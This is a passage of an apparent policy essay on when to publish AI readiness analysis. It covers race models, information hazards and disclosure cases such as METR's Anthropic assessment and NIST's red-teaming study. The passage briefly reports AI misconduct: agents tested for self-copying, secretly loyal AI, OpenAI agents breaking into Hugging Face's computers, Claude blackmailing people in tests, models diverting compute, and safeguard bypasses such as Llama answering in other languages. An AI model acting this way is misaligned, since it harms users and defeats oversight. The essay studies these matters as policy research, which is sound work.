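In Ding's numerical example, a warning prompts defences that lower the chance of an accident by three percentage points, but if the rival accelerates, the chance rises by four. Warnings therefore reduce the risk on average as long as fewer than 75% of them lead the rival to accelerate. When the company receives a modest reward for reporting, the rival accelerates after 61% of warnings, and each warning lowers the chance of an accident by about 0.6 points on average. With a larger reward, the rival always accelerates, and each warning raises the chance by one point.

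Ding also shows that if a company's only benefit from warning others is a lower chance of an accident that would hurt it too, its voluntary warnings reduce the overall risk. This is not guaranteed if the company benefits from warning in other ways. Similarly, an institute that gains funding or publicity from a striking framework might publish it even when the expected effect on safety is poor.

The rival in Ding's model accelerates only if a warning is good evidence that the sender is ahead. An independent researcher has no AI project, so an ordinary readiness framework should prompt little acceleration of this kind. A report based on inside access to a developer, like METR's assessment of Anthropic, could prompt more. There is some evidence that companies respond to signs of progress. Ding cites OpenAI's account of starting a targeted effort on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics within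 days of hearing rumours of a breakthrough elsewhere. But Ding says it can't be determined from public records whether Anthropic's disclosure of Mythos changed OpenAI's release schedule.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) includes society's preparedness in its model of an AI race. Two firms can speed up, slow down or pause at any time, and they risk a disaster whenever the more advanced one is ahead of a safety threshold. The threshold can represent the state of safety research or "institutional preparedness". It rises at speed *g*, where the maximum speed of AI development is 1.

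In the simplest version, the firms face a constant rate of disaster, *λ*, whenever the leader is above the threshold. A firm's profits grow at rate *α* with its own capability and fall at rate *β* with its rival's. If *λ* is below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*), the firms cannot sustain a shared slowdown. If *λ* is above (1 − *g*)*α*, they can sustain one, and permanent racing is no longer an equilibrium. Between the two values, either outcome is possible.

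Suppose *α* is 2, *β* is 1 and *λ* is 0.45. With *g* at 0.5, the lower limit is 0.5, which is above *λ*, so the firms race. If institutions improve faster and *g* rises to 0.8, the limits fall to 0.2 and 0.4, both below *λ*. The firms then have reason to slow down together, because they have less to gain from outrunning institutions that are improving quickly. A readiness framework that helped governments prepare faster could therefore slow the race as well as make its results less dangerous. However, the model doesn't include what would make *g* rise, or the publication of any information.

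Fudenberg and Koh also found that a shared slowdown is harder to sustain when firms can hide their most advanced systems, because a firm can build a larger lead before its rival notices. In an earlier paper, *Racing to Ruin* (2026), they found that both firms go further into danger when each is slow to learn that the other has stopped. But when the firms only partly trust each other, learning this faster can also do harm, because each may wait to see the other stop first.

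No published race model appears to include investors who learn from published analysis, or an outside researcher who assesses how prepared society is. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) comes closest to including investors. In its model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but can raise or lower the risk of catastrophe. This supports the step from capital to capability in the investor feedback loop, but doesn't explain what attracted the capital. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) adds companies that buy access to AI models, but no financial investors. Ding builds on a 1990 accounting model by Wagenhofer in which a firm's disclosure reaches both capital markets and a rival, so it should be possible to include both audiences in a model of an AI race.

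### Who could use the information?

A less formal framework can include readers that the race models leave out. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) asked in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* when publishing research helps people who would misuse it more than those who would guard against misuse. The answer depends on whether each group would have obtained the knowledge anyway and whether it can understand and apply it. The benefit to defenders also depends on how many more people would work on a solution, whether a good one exists, and how hard it would be to put into practice everywhere.

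A publication helps attackers most when they are capable enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it themselves. Shevlane and Dafoe called this the "Goldilocks zone". Publishing a software flaw often favours defenders, because attackers may well find the flaw anyway and the software's maker can send every user a fix. But when a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key in 2003, the only complete remedy was to replace master-key systems altogether, which would have been slow and expensive. Some knowledge, such as the design of a uranium centrifuge, hardly helps defenders at all.

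Shevlane and Dafoe concluded that openness probably improves security less in AI than in computer security, because AI misuse often exploits social habits. Their example is a telephone fraud in which criminals imitated a chief executive's voice. The fraud relied on people's trust in familiar voices, which a software patch can't fix.

They had deliberate attackers in mind, but an appendix extends the approach to people who use research carelessly or put other goals ahead of its risks. This second group could include developers and investors who speed up AI. The table applies the questions to these developers and investors and to the people a readiness framework is meant to help.

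| Question | Developers and investors who might accelerate AI | Regulators and institutions that might prepare |
|---|---|---|
| Would they have known anyway? | Leading developers mostly would; general investors and newcomers might not | Specialist AI institutes often would; many ministries and hospitals would not |
| Can they use it? | Investors can act on a forecast; engineers can do little with a list of public-sector gaps | Only if they have staff, money and legal powers |
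| Does it prompt more work? | Perhaps, if it makes AI look closer or easier to sell | Yes, if it assigns a problem to someone who can solve it |
| Is there an effective response? | They can spend more, within limits set by chips, electricity and staff | It varies from gap to gap |
| How easily does the response spread? | One large investor can act alone | One law can cover a whole industry; better habits need many organisations to change |

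The readers in the Goldilocks zone who would speed up AI development are investors outside the field and governments or companies that have money but no firm plans for AI. There may be few of them, but one with billions to spend could matter more than thousands of ordinary readers. Institutions also have a Goldilocks zone, because a framework will do little for a ministry with no one to carry out its advice or for an institute that helped write it.

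The balance can therefore differ between parts of the same document. Gandhi and colleagues found gaps in Australia's DNA screening and government cybersecurity. Parliament could close the first with a single law, but the second is harder to fix because each public body has to change its own practices. A forecast that AI will soon automate a profession is riskier to publish than either finding. Investors can act on it within days, while a government may need years to reform training and benefits, so publication could favour acceleration over preparation even if investors and the government believed the forecast equally.

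Even then, publication might be worthwhile for reasons other than security. Shevlane and Dafoe deliberately left out such benefits, which include greater civilian control over science, and said their framework should be only one part of a decision about publishing.

They also rejected the excuse that someone else will soon publish the same thing. They argued that researchers should ask which decision they would want the whole field to make. Under this test, an institute can't justify publishing an alarming forecast just because others are about to release similar ones. But the test counts against withholding a list of public-sector gaps. If every institute kept such lists private, each ministry would have to find its own weaknesses, while the leading AI developers would carry on much as before.

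## How have AI policy researchers decided what to publish?

Researchers seldom formally apply tests like Shevlane and Dafoe's. Most decide case by case, and only some explain their reasons. In the best-documented decisions since 2018, they have usually published their analysis of society and withheld technical detail. METR's assessment of Anthropic is the hardest case, because its conclusion was of great public interest but rested largely on technical evidence.

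### OpenAI and MIRI in 2018

In its April 2018 charter, OpenAI, then a nonprofit, said it expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future" (quoted in Axios, *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*). In the same sentence, it predicted that sharing safety, policy and standards research would become more important.

In March 2023, OpenAI withheld technical details about GPT-4 but published an analysis of how language models could affect work. Its technical report on GPT-4 left out the model's architecture, size and training data, and gave competition and safety as the reasons. Because it cited both, outsiders couldn't tell how much safety influenced the decision. Within days, OpenAI researchers and an outside economist published *GPTs are GPTs*, which estimated that language models could affect at least a tenth of the tasks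 of about 80% of American workers. The paper also shows that societal analysis can interest investors, who could read an estimate of affected jobs as an estimate of the market.

In November 2018, seven months after OpenAI published its charter, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) adopted a much stricter publication policy. MIRI is a nonprofit that Yudkowsky co-founded to work on controlling very advanced AI. Researchers normally publish unless there is a reason not to, but MIRI's executive director, Nate Soares, announced that the institute would keep most results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific benefit to safety. MIRI feared that open publication could help others build a superintelligent machine that nobody could control.

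Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, told Axios that the step was useful if only because it would produce data about the consequences, but it produced very little data. In December 2020 MIRI announced that the main research programme behind the policy had largely failed. Most of the work was private, so other researchers could learn little from the failure.

MIRI's policy covered technical results, and its leaders did not apply it to their warnings. In 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers calling for a halt to the development of superintelligence. By Altman's account, Yudkowsky's warnings had already helped attract funding to AI. Yudkowsky and Soares evidently thought that by 2025 the benefit of warning the public outweighed the risk of further encouraging developers.

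### Strategy in private documents

Strategy and policy research fit neither of MIRI's categories. Around 2019, people outside the main institutions complained that too much of it was private. They had heard that researchers at OpenAI and at the Future of Humanity Institute, Bostrom's institute at Oxford, were discussing AI strategy in invitation-only Google documents. Outsiders could not correct these documents and might waste months repeating the work in them. One proposal was to start a separate public discussion, partly because different settings have different blind spots. Bitcoin, for instance, came from an informal online forum rather than a university.

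Defenders of the private documents thought public strategy work would probably do harm, because good work would create information hazards and bad work would spread confusion. Their critics found this far too sweeping and pointed to two published works that seemed to have done good: Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence*, on the possibility that advanced AI will arrive as a collection of services, and *The Unilateralist's Curse*, on the danger that the most optimistic member of a group acts alone. The defenders answered that both works came out of private discussion and were published once they were finished.

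That answer narrows the disagreement to who gets to see the drafts, if both sides accept publication of the finished work. Drafts can contain careless speculation that an author would later cut, so there is some reason to restrict them. But the few people who can read them also decide which questions get asked, and a newcomer with a good objection has no way of knowing that they need to hear it.

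Another participant doubted that strategy could be separated from technical facts. A government that prioritizes biosecurity over other risks reveals something about what it believes biology can do. The participant's example was the Space Shuttle, which the United States justified as a way to save money although the figures did not support this. Soviet officials assumed that it had a secret use and built a copy to be ready when that use was revealed, but there apparently was none. The story is usually told as a warning about what strategies reveal, but it also applies to secrecy, because the Soviet officials were reacting to a gap in the explanation. An institute that tells governments to prepare urgently for something it refuses to describe could prompt similar guessing.

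Ajeya Cotra's draft report on AI timelines, from September 2020, was publicly available, though it is sometimes remembered as an example of restricted circulation. Cotra, then at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated when developers could afford enough computing power to train AI that would transform the economy. Cotra used the human brain as one guide to how much they would need, and the central estimate was about 2050. Cotra put the draft in an online folder that anyone could open, announced it on a public forum and asked for comments. The only restriction was a request that readers not spread it widely in a superficial form, such as by posting the main graphs on Twitter.

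Cotra explained the request by saying that the report might contain errors and that its conclusions were not yet Open Philanthropy's official view, and did not cite a risk of accelerating AI development. Readers discussed and criticised the report in detail, and in 2022 Cotra moved the central estimate earlier, to about 2040. The request could still have limited an attention hazard, since a bare graph of arrival dates reaches many more people than a long document full of qualifications. It barely hindered people who wanted to check the reasoning.

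### ARC Evals and the details of agents

In the summer of 2023, ARC Evals, the team that became METR, published a report on whether AI agents could acquire resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles without human help. The team built four agents from language models and gave them 12 tasks. The agents completed only the easiest ones.

The team published the task descriptions and overall results, but left out full transcripts of the agents' attempts and many details of how it had built the agents. A developer could have used those details to make a better agent, and a legislator needed only the result. But other evaluators could not tell whether the agents had failed because the models were weak or because the team had built poor agents around them, which is a serious gap in a report meant to reassure people about what models cannot do. Christiano's argument from the same summer for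 sharing capability information was a reason to release more.

METR later released more. In November 2024 it published RE-Bench, a test of how well agents do AI research engineering, along with the test environments, data on human experts and records of what the agents did. It did so even though automated AI research is a main concern in the roadmap argument. It is hard to say whether the release sped anything up, since leading developers were already building their own agents and tests.

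### AI 2027 and Plan A

The AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's research group, chose full publication from the start. In April 2025 it released *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario in which AI companies automate their own research while the United States and China race each other. In one of its two endings the race continues and AI kills almost everyone, and in the other the leading American project slows down in time. The group also published the forecasts and assumptions behind the scenario.

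Some critics thought the scenario could help bring about what it described. Saffron Huang, a co-founder of the Collective Intelligence Project, which studies public participation in technology, complained that making frightening outcomes look unavoidable made them more likely. The authors had described the scenario as a prediction, not a recommendation. In an essay published the same month, Kokotajlo argued against secret AGI projects and also gave a more general answer to this concern, that rivals were racing anyway.

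Vice President JD Vance's reaction to *AI 2027* supports arguments both for and against publication. Vance had read the scenario, and in May 2025 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could pause AI if it seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too. A senior official had taken the scenario seriously enough to discuss its subject in public, which few readiness frameworks achieve. But his first concern was the race with China, as one would expect from the 2023 essay on spreading messages. He may well have held that view before reading the scenario, so the interview can't show that *AI 2027* made him more inclined to race.

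In July 2026 the group published its recommendations as Plan A. According to Axios' *First look*, the plan would delay superintelligence until 2040 through an agreement among the major powers, including a slowdown that the United States and China could verify. Kokotajlo told Axios that the delay would give society more time to prepare. He expected resistance but thought it was still good to recommend the right policy, even if the audience probably wouldn't listen.

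Plan A responds to the complaint that the first scenario described a race but no way out of it. It came out 15 months later, so some people who read the forecast may never have seen it. This is an argument for publishing a forecast and its remedies together, as most readiness frameworks already do.

The plan also takes openness much further than *AI 2027* did. AI companies would reveal almost everything except model weights and customer data, and outsiders could see nearly any experiment that a company's own researchers could see. Ordinarily this would help every slower developer catch up, and supporters of the plan admit that it would wipe out very valuable trade secrets and much of the American lead. The plan would therefore limit how fast anyone may develop AI, so that a company that learned a rival's best method could not simply use it to race ahead. Publishing technical details without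 such limits, which do not yet exist, would be much riskier.

### A report about seizing power

Forethought published its report on AI-enabled coups in the same month as *AI 2027*. The worry is that the report's warnings about secretly loyal AI could give ideas to a general, a president or the head of an AI company. This risk has little to do with accelerating AI development, and there seems to be no published account of whether Forethought weighed it before releasing the report.

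The decision is still fairly easy to defend. The people best placed to misuse AI in this way already control governments or AI projects, and their advisers could think of secret loyalties themselves. The legislators, military officers, judges and AI company employees who could stop them are far more numerous and mostly have other things to think about. Many of the precautions also need public agreement, since an officer cannot refuse to deploy a suspicious system by citing a rule that nobody has discussed. A technical appendix on how to hide a secret loyalty from testers would be harder to defend publishing. It would also help auditors, but only a few, and its author could send it to them privately.

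### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Deciding what to publish was harder for METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Governments could use the assessment to judge how much time they had left to prepare, but the best evidence was inside Anthropic, and publishing it could have helped the company's competitors.

Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, METR had the equivalent of roughly two and a half full-time employees working inside Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use Anthropic's models for free, mostly to analyse data. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the access was better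 than METR had expected, but Anthropic could refuse individual requests. METR did not request or receive access to unreleased models.

Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though 1.3 or three times as fast would not have surprised them. Their main published measurement was Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score. That score had risen about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses gave results from 1.1 to 2.9, and METR got 1.4 when it included models from every developer.

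METR also guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

Anthropic could redact anything that was not public, and it redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence it could not describe: key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said he agreed with many of METR's conclusions. Brinsa recounts that McCandlish conceded the redactions made the work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. METR recorded this rationale without endorsing it, and wrote that readers would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

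The redactions were unusual even for METR's work with AI companies. In METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the redacted information was unimportant to the conclusions except where METR said otherwise. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under harsher terms. Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review, but it removed nothing. Anthropic's formal powers therefore don't explain the difference, which is probably due to the subject, because evidence about whether a model might misbehave is much less useful to a competitor than evidence about what is speeding up research.

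### What readers could check

| METR's conclusion | What readers could examine | What they had to take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Models are improving about twice as fast | Benchmark scores on a chart, the fitted trends, and how the result changes with other methods | The scores of unreleased models and most of the other measures of acceleration |
| AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration | Some remarks from interviews, and informal polls of staff | Most of the reasoning behind the estimate |
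| No known bottleneck will stop further acceleration | The conclusion itself | The analysis of bottlenecks and Anthropic's forecasts |

The chart was useful even without the rest because it included models that Anthropic had never released, dated by when most employees could use them. These models made it hard to argue that Anthropic's model Mythos had been a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old pace. Mowshowitz noted that one could argue this if the chart showed only public models.

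A few days after publication, the LessWrong user dprkay (2026) tested the same idea in *dprkay's Shortform* by having an AI model redraw the chart without trend lines, with public models only, and with only the largest models of each period. dprkay thought METR's data ruled out a jump with no later acceleration, but the data did fit a jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before. This check lowered the estimate without overturning it. dprkay also guessed from the dates and scores which unreleased models were versions of the same system, and which one belonged to the Mythos family. A competitor could have made the same guesses, so Anthropic had not removed every clue about its unreleased work.

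Outsiders could not check the causes in this way. Some of the published evidence even points to another cause. One Anthropic researcher said hiring was probably the biggest factor in the speed-up, and the staff had no consensus about how much was due to AI. METR had other evidence for its 80%, but Cotra (2026) observed in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that the reasons were redacted. Cotra had joined METR by then but had not worked on the assessment or seen the full version.

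Cotra's essay shows how much outsiders could build on the conclusion alone. It treats a model's overall capability as the product of training compute and better software. If the two contributed equally to past progress and only software has since sped up, software must improve three times as fast for overall capability to improve twice as fast. Software progress depends on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments. If these matter equally and the computing power has not grown faster, researchers must do 3² = 9 times as much work. Cotra estimated a range of four to nine times, then raised it to roughly ten because the easiest improvements are made first.

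The result is close to the 12-fold speed-up that Anthropic staff reported in informal polls, which METR treated as very loose evidence. But squaring a number also magnifies any error in it. On the same assumptions, and if AI causes all of the acceleration, METR's low figure of 1.3 implies that researchers get through about 2.6 times as much work, and its high figure of 3 implies 25 times as much. A government would prepare very differently for these two cases, and the redacted evidence might have helped readers judge which was more likely.

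Readers also learned nothing about how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety and making models more capable. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway, before METR had reached a conclusion. Bot Mutiny also notes that METR disclosed a possible conflict of interest. One team member had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without the conflict reviewed that person's work. METR added that it could lose access to companies in the future if it criticised redactions. Readers who must rely on an evaluator's judgement have good reason to want these disclosures.

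One part of the exercise did give the public a check on Anthropic. In August the company had said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could compare this with a private version of the same risk report, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two and admitted that the true figure could plausibly be higher. Brinsa reports that METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. METR could correct the public impression without revealing how Anthropic trains its models.

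### Did the redactions prevent acceleration?

The redacted report still changed many people's minds. Within a week, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved the AI Futures Project's forecasts earlier. Kokotajlo, who had expected the fastest progress of anyone in the group, had given even odds that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers would arrive before 2029. Now all the update's authors thought it likely in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown, though they said this depended on METR being right. Davidson, a Forethought researcher who co-wrote the report on coups, likewise took METR's findings "at face value" in *Updates from METR report* (2026) and concluded that full automation of AI research was closer than he had thought.

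These readers trusted METR more than they would have trusted Anthropic, so they could learn from the report without seeing most of its evidence. This helps governments that want to prepare, but it also means that Anthropic's redactions did little to address most of the roadmap argument. The redactions withheld details that engineers, mainly at rival developers, might use to reproduce the acceleration in AI research. An investor or a defence ministry could still learn that the research was accelerating and faced no obvious obstacle. That conclusion might attract investment or alarm a rival government.

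Outsiders can't easily judge whether even the engineers lost much from the redactions. A list of bottlenecks could save a rival months of work on the wrong problem. An estimate of how quickly Anthropic's algorithms are improving would help less, since it would show how far ahead the company is but not how it got there. Anthropic gave the same general reason for redacting both.

Secrecy can also make the analysis worse. For months before the *Frontier Risk Report* came out, only a small group within METR could see and discuss everything the companies had supplied. When more colleagues could discuss it, new considerations and ways of framing the problem came up. The acceleration assessment dealt with evidence that both METR and Anthropic found hard to interpret, so it would probably have gained at least as much from wider discussion.

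Mowshowitz would have liked fewer redactions but accepted them if the alternative was no report. He also relayed the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic. The first pressure on the company from a legislature came on November 27, when Liam Byrne, who chairs the committee on business, innovation, science and trade in Britain's House of Commons, asked for the full report and the basis of the redactions.

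Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026) wrote for the company, in the letter *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, that the missing information was highly sensitive commercially and could accelerate other developers. White accepted that withholding it "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called this a trade-off that Anthropic was still assessing. White also mentioned that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted legislation to include a speed limit on AI that improves itself. A company that wants the industry to slow down can consistently keep useful methods from its rivals. But legislators would need the kind of evidence that Anthropic withheld to decide where to set the limit.

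Byrne replied the same day under the same heading, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026). He recognised the case for not publishing commercially sensitive material, but thought Anthropic's reasoning strengthened concerns that AI companies were putting competition ahead of public safety. He asked for a confidential copy by December 11. Anthropic had not distinguished between publishing the report and sharing it confidentially. A rival developer cannot learn from a copy that only a parliamentary committee has read, so the danger of acceleration would justify a second refusal only if the committee were likely to leak it.

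## What else leads governments and companies to withhold societal analysis?

Byrne suspected that Anthropic was putting competition ahead of the public. Outsiders can seldom settle such a question, because they can't read an unpublished document to judge whether it is dangerous or embarrassing. Since 2024, American officials and OpenAI have both been accused of withholding analysis of AI for political or commercial reasons. None of them has publicly given the risk of accelerating AI development as the reason.

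### The NIST red-teaming study

In October 2024, around 40 AI researchers spent two days at a security conference in Arlington, Virginia, red teaming AI systems, or trying to make them misbehave. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US government's measurement agency, ran the exercise with the nonprofit Humane Intelligence. The researchers found 139 new ways to get around the systems' safeguards, according to The Decoder's *Political pressure reportedly kept a major AI vulnerability study under wraps*, which draws on reporting by *WIRED*. For instance, Meta's language model Llama would share information about joining terrorist groups when asked in Russian, Marathi, Telugu or Gujarati.

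The exercise also tested NIST's own framework for classifying the risks of generative AI. The researchers used it to plan their attacks and judged whether it helped. Some of its categories were reportedly too vague to be useful, which any company or agency relying on it would have wanted to know.

NIST never released the finished report. Several people familiar with the matter told *WIRED* that the agency withheld it to avoid a conflict with the incoming Trump administration. One participant suspected that officials objected to topics connected with diversity and inclusion. A former NIST employee said that releasing similar studies had been "very difficult" even under President Biden. NIST and the Commerce Department, which oversees it, declined to comment, so the public has only anonymous accounts of the motive. In its July 2025 AI action plan, the Trump administration called for the same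 kind of testing but also told NIST to remove terms such as "misinformation" from its guidance.

A real hazard could partly explain the decision to withhold. A list of 139 working attacks is a data hazard, and the companies would have needed time to fix the flaws. But NIST could have left out the attacks and still published its assessment of the risk framework.

*Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025), a later paper by the organisers, names NIST as the partner in an earlier online exercise with 457 participants, but mentions only "an undisclosed U.S. government partner" for the Arlington event. Leaving out the agency's name would not stop anyone from copying an attack, so politics is a more likely reason for the omission than security.

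NIST did publish a report on the earlier exercise. *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)* (Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, 2025) describes tests of seven applications from five organisations. For example, testers tried to make a film and television assistant reveal spoilers, or a meal planner give harmful advice. The new administration evidently did not block all research of this kind. But spoilers are a much safer subject than terrorism, both politically and for security, so we cannot tell from this comparison why NIST withheld the other report.

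The restrictions may since have widened. In June 2026 the Office of Senator Budd (2026) wrote to two White House officials about reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing centre, had been ordered not to publish its findings from tests of the most advanced models.

### The White House framework for reviewing models

Under President Trump's June 2026 order on AI, officials would classify the tests that determine which models are powerful enough to need review. They would also write a voluntary framework, which the order did not classify, for companies to give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before release and to let selected "trusted partners" use such models early. This framework is a set of procedures and not a readiness framework, but a hospital or an allied government preparing for the next powerful model could use it in similar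 ways.

Officials finished the framework by the start of August. The White House planned to show it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, and the order did not require publication. An unnamed official told reporters that being unclassified did not mean "we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

Companies that were not at the briefing had to guess what the framework covered. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* that it applied to closed models that had state-of-the-art capabilities and posed a national-security risk. A person familiar with the briefing said the framework did not clearly define either phrase. It appeared to exclude open models. This might help their developers, who would face fewer obstacles, or hurt them if customers came to prefer models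 that seemed to have the government's approval.

Critics who otherwise disagree about regulating AI united against the secrecy. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that more than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that led the coalition with the Center for Democracy and Technology, argued that Congress needed the full text while working on its own rules for advanced AI (ARI, 2026).

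The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the framework under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) and sued on September 1. Its *Complaint* (2026) requests the procedures, the names of the participants and the legal authority for the programme, but not the classified tests or thresholds. It contrasts the government's silence with OpenAI's response after OpenAI's AI agents broke into the computers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page account of what went wrong, and METR and Redwood Research had published their own analysis. Protect Democracy argued that researchers working on this kind of failure could not know whether the government's review tested for it.

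On October 30 the Office of the National Cyber Director replied that it had found 30 records, totalling 60 pages, and would release none of them. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the list that came with the refusal:

| Records | Pages | Main grounds for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| The framework, dated July 31 | 7 | National security, a law on sharing cybersecurity information, and internal deliberation |
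| A draft executive order from May, which includes discussion of legal authority | 7 | Internal deliberation and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI companies identifying trusted partners | 46 | National security, the same cybersecurity law, and commercial confidentiality |

The refusal came despite an agreement the two sides reached in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. As of November 6, Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

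The national-security exemption covers only information that officials have properly classified, which seems to conflict with the official's remark in August. Officials may have classified the framework afterwards, or the remark may have been imprecise.

Withholding the names of the trusted partners is the easiest part to defend, because someone who wanted to steal an unreleased model that was good at finding security flaws could use them to learn which organisations already had it. That danger should fade once the company releases the model to everyone, although the customer lists might still be commercially sensitive. The seven-page framework could also contain details of how the government secures the models it is reviewing. The office said it could not separate out any part for release, but it is hard to believe that every sentence is dangerous.

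Officials also benefit from secrecy. In *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*, Allen (2026) wrote for Protect Democracy that the executive branch was now choosing which companies could release products and which customers got access, with no oversight from Congress or the public. A secret framework would make it harder to notice if officials favoured one company over another.

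### OpenAI's economic research

eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* summarises a *WIRED* report in which sources alleged that OpenAI had become reluctant to publish research on AI's negative economic effects. Tom Cunningham, one of the company's economists studying how AI affects work and growth, left in September 2025. According to eWeek, his farewell message described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company. At least one other member of the team had left.

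In October 2024, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which had worked on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI, and moved the team's economic researchers elsewhere in the company (Fortune, 2024).

OpenAI replied that its economists did "rigorous analysis" that helped policymakers and the public understand AI's effects, including disruption. Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy* also quotes a memo in which OpenAI's head of strategy told staff that the company should still discuss hard subjects. But the head of strategy added that because OpenAI was putting AI into the world, "we are expected to take agency for the outcomes", so the company should "build the solutions" as well as point out problems.

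The allegation comes from former employees and anonymous sources. No suppressed paper has become public, so outsiders cannot compare what OpenAI published with anything it held back. Still, the memo is consistent with a separate account from a former OpenAI policy researcher, who said in 2025 that it had become much harder to get approval for a policy paper that presented a problem without a solution.

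A company can reasonably want its researchers to suggest remedies. But requiring remedies before publication would hold back findings about problems that nobody yet knows how to solve, and governments need the most warning about those. An estimate of how many clerical jobs AI will replace within three years would be useful to a labour ministry even if OpenAI had no idea what to do about the job losses.

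A company could also use a hazard claim to hide its real reason for withholding such an estimate. It could say that it was withholding the figures to avoid encouraging investors, when it actually feared that legislators would read them and propose a tax on automation. OpenAI has not made this argument, but if any developer did, outsiders would have trouble telling which motive was the real one.

### Safety hoarding

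Some AI safety researchers suspect that companies also keep important safety findings internal for commercial gain, which they call safety hoarding. They are confident that leading developers leave some safety research unpublished, but much less confident about why.

They suggest several motives. Business customers want reliable products, so a technique that stops an AI agent from misbehaving can be a selling point as long as rivals don't have it. Unflattering results can bring bad publicity and attention from regulators. A company might also hold back a safety method until the law requires one, then keep selling while its competitors catch up. That plan could easily fail, because a rival may discover the method first. Publishing early would also give the company longer to build a reputation for safety.

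Bad publicity is a realistic worry. In 2025 Anthropic published tests in which its model Claude blackmailed people or reported users to the authorities. Much of the press coverage was hostile, and some researchers thought Anthropic had suffered for its openness. Others replied that the company had seemed to present reporting users as a feature, although Anthropic had described the more extreme cases as concerning.

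There is some evidence that competition affects what companies publish. The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. Former staff said the company was especially wary of papers that might help competitors or make its Gemini models look worse than rival ones. Two researchers at Anthropic gave a more favourable account of their own employer, saying that staff were generally free to publish safety work but that not all of it was worth the effort of publishing. In the self-driving car industry, Sandhaus and colleagues found in 2025 that companies were reluctant to share crash data partly because they saw safety knowledge as a competitive advantage.

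The people who raise the concern also think that innocent reasons probably explain most unpublished safety research. Writing a paper takes time that a team could spend on its next project, and many results are small improvements that few outsiders would miss. Other findings would help attackers or make AI more capable as well as safer. For instance, better methods for supervising AI on work that people struggle to check also make it more useful.

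One critic doubted that hoarding work on the gravest risks makes commercial sense. A catastrophe would harm everyone, whichever company they bought from, so customers have little reason to pay extra for a supplier that makes one slightly less likely. The reply was that everyday and catastrophic failures overlap. For example, when a model diverts computing power to unauthorised tasks, it costs its owner money, and the behaviour may also be an early sign of something worse.

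If companies do hoard safety research, their safety teams repeat each other's work. Some of this repetition is useful because it checks the original result, but the rest wastes time. A competitor may also build a more powerful model without a precaution that already exists.

Societal analysis seldom contains a technique that a company could sell, so companies have less competitive reason to withhold it. The reputational reason is probably stronger, because a paper on job losses or concentrated power can make a company's whole business look bad, which a software update cannot fix.

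### The Franck Report

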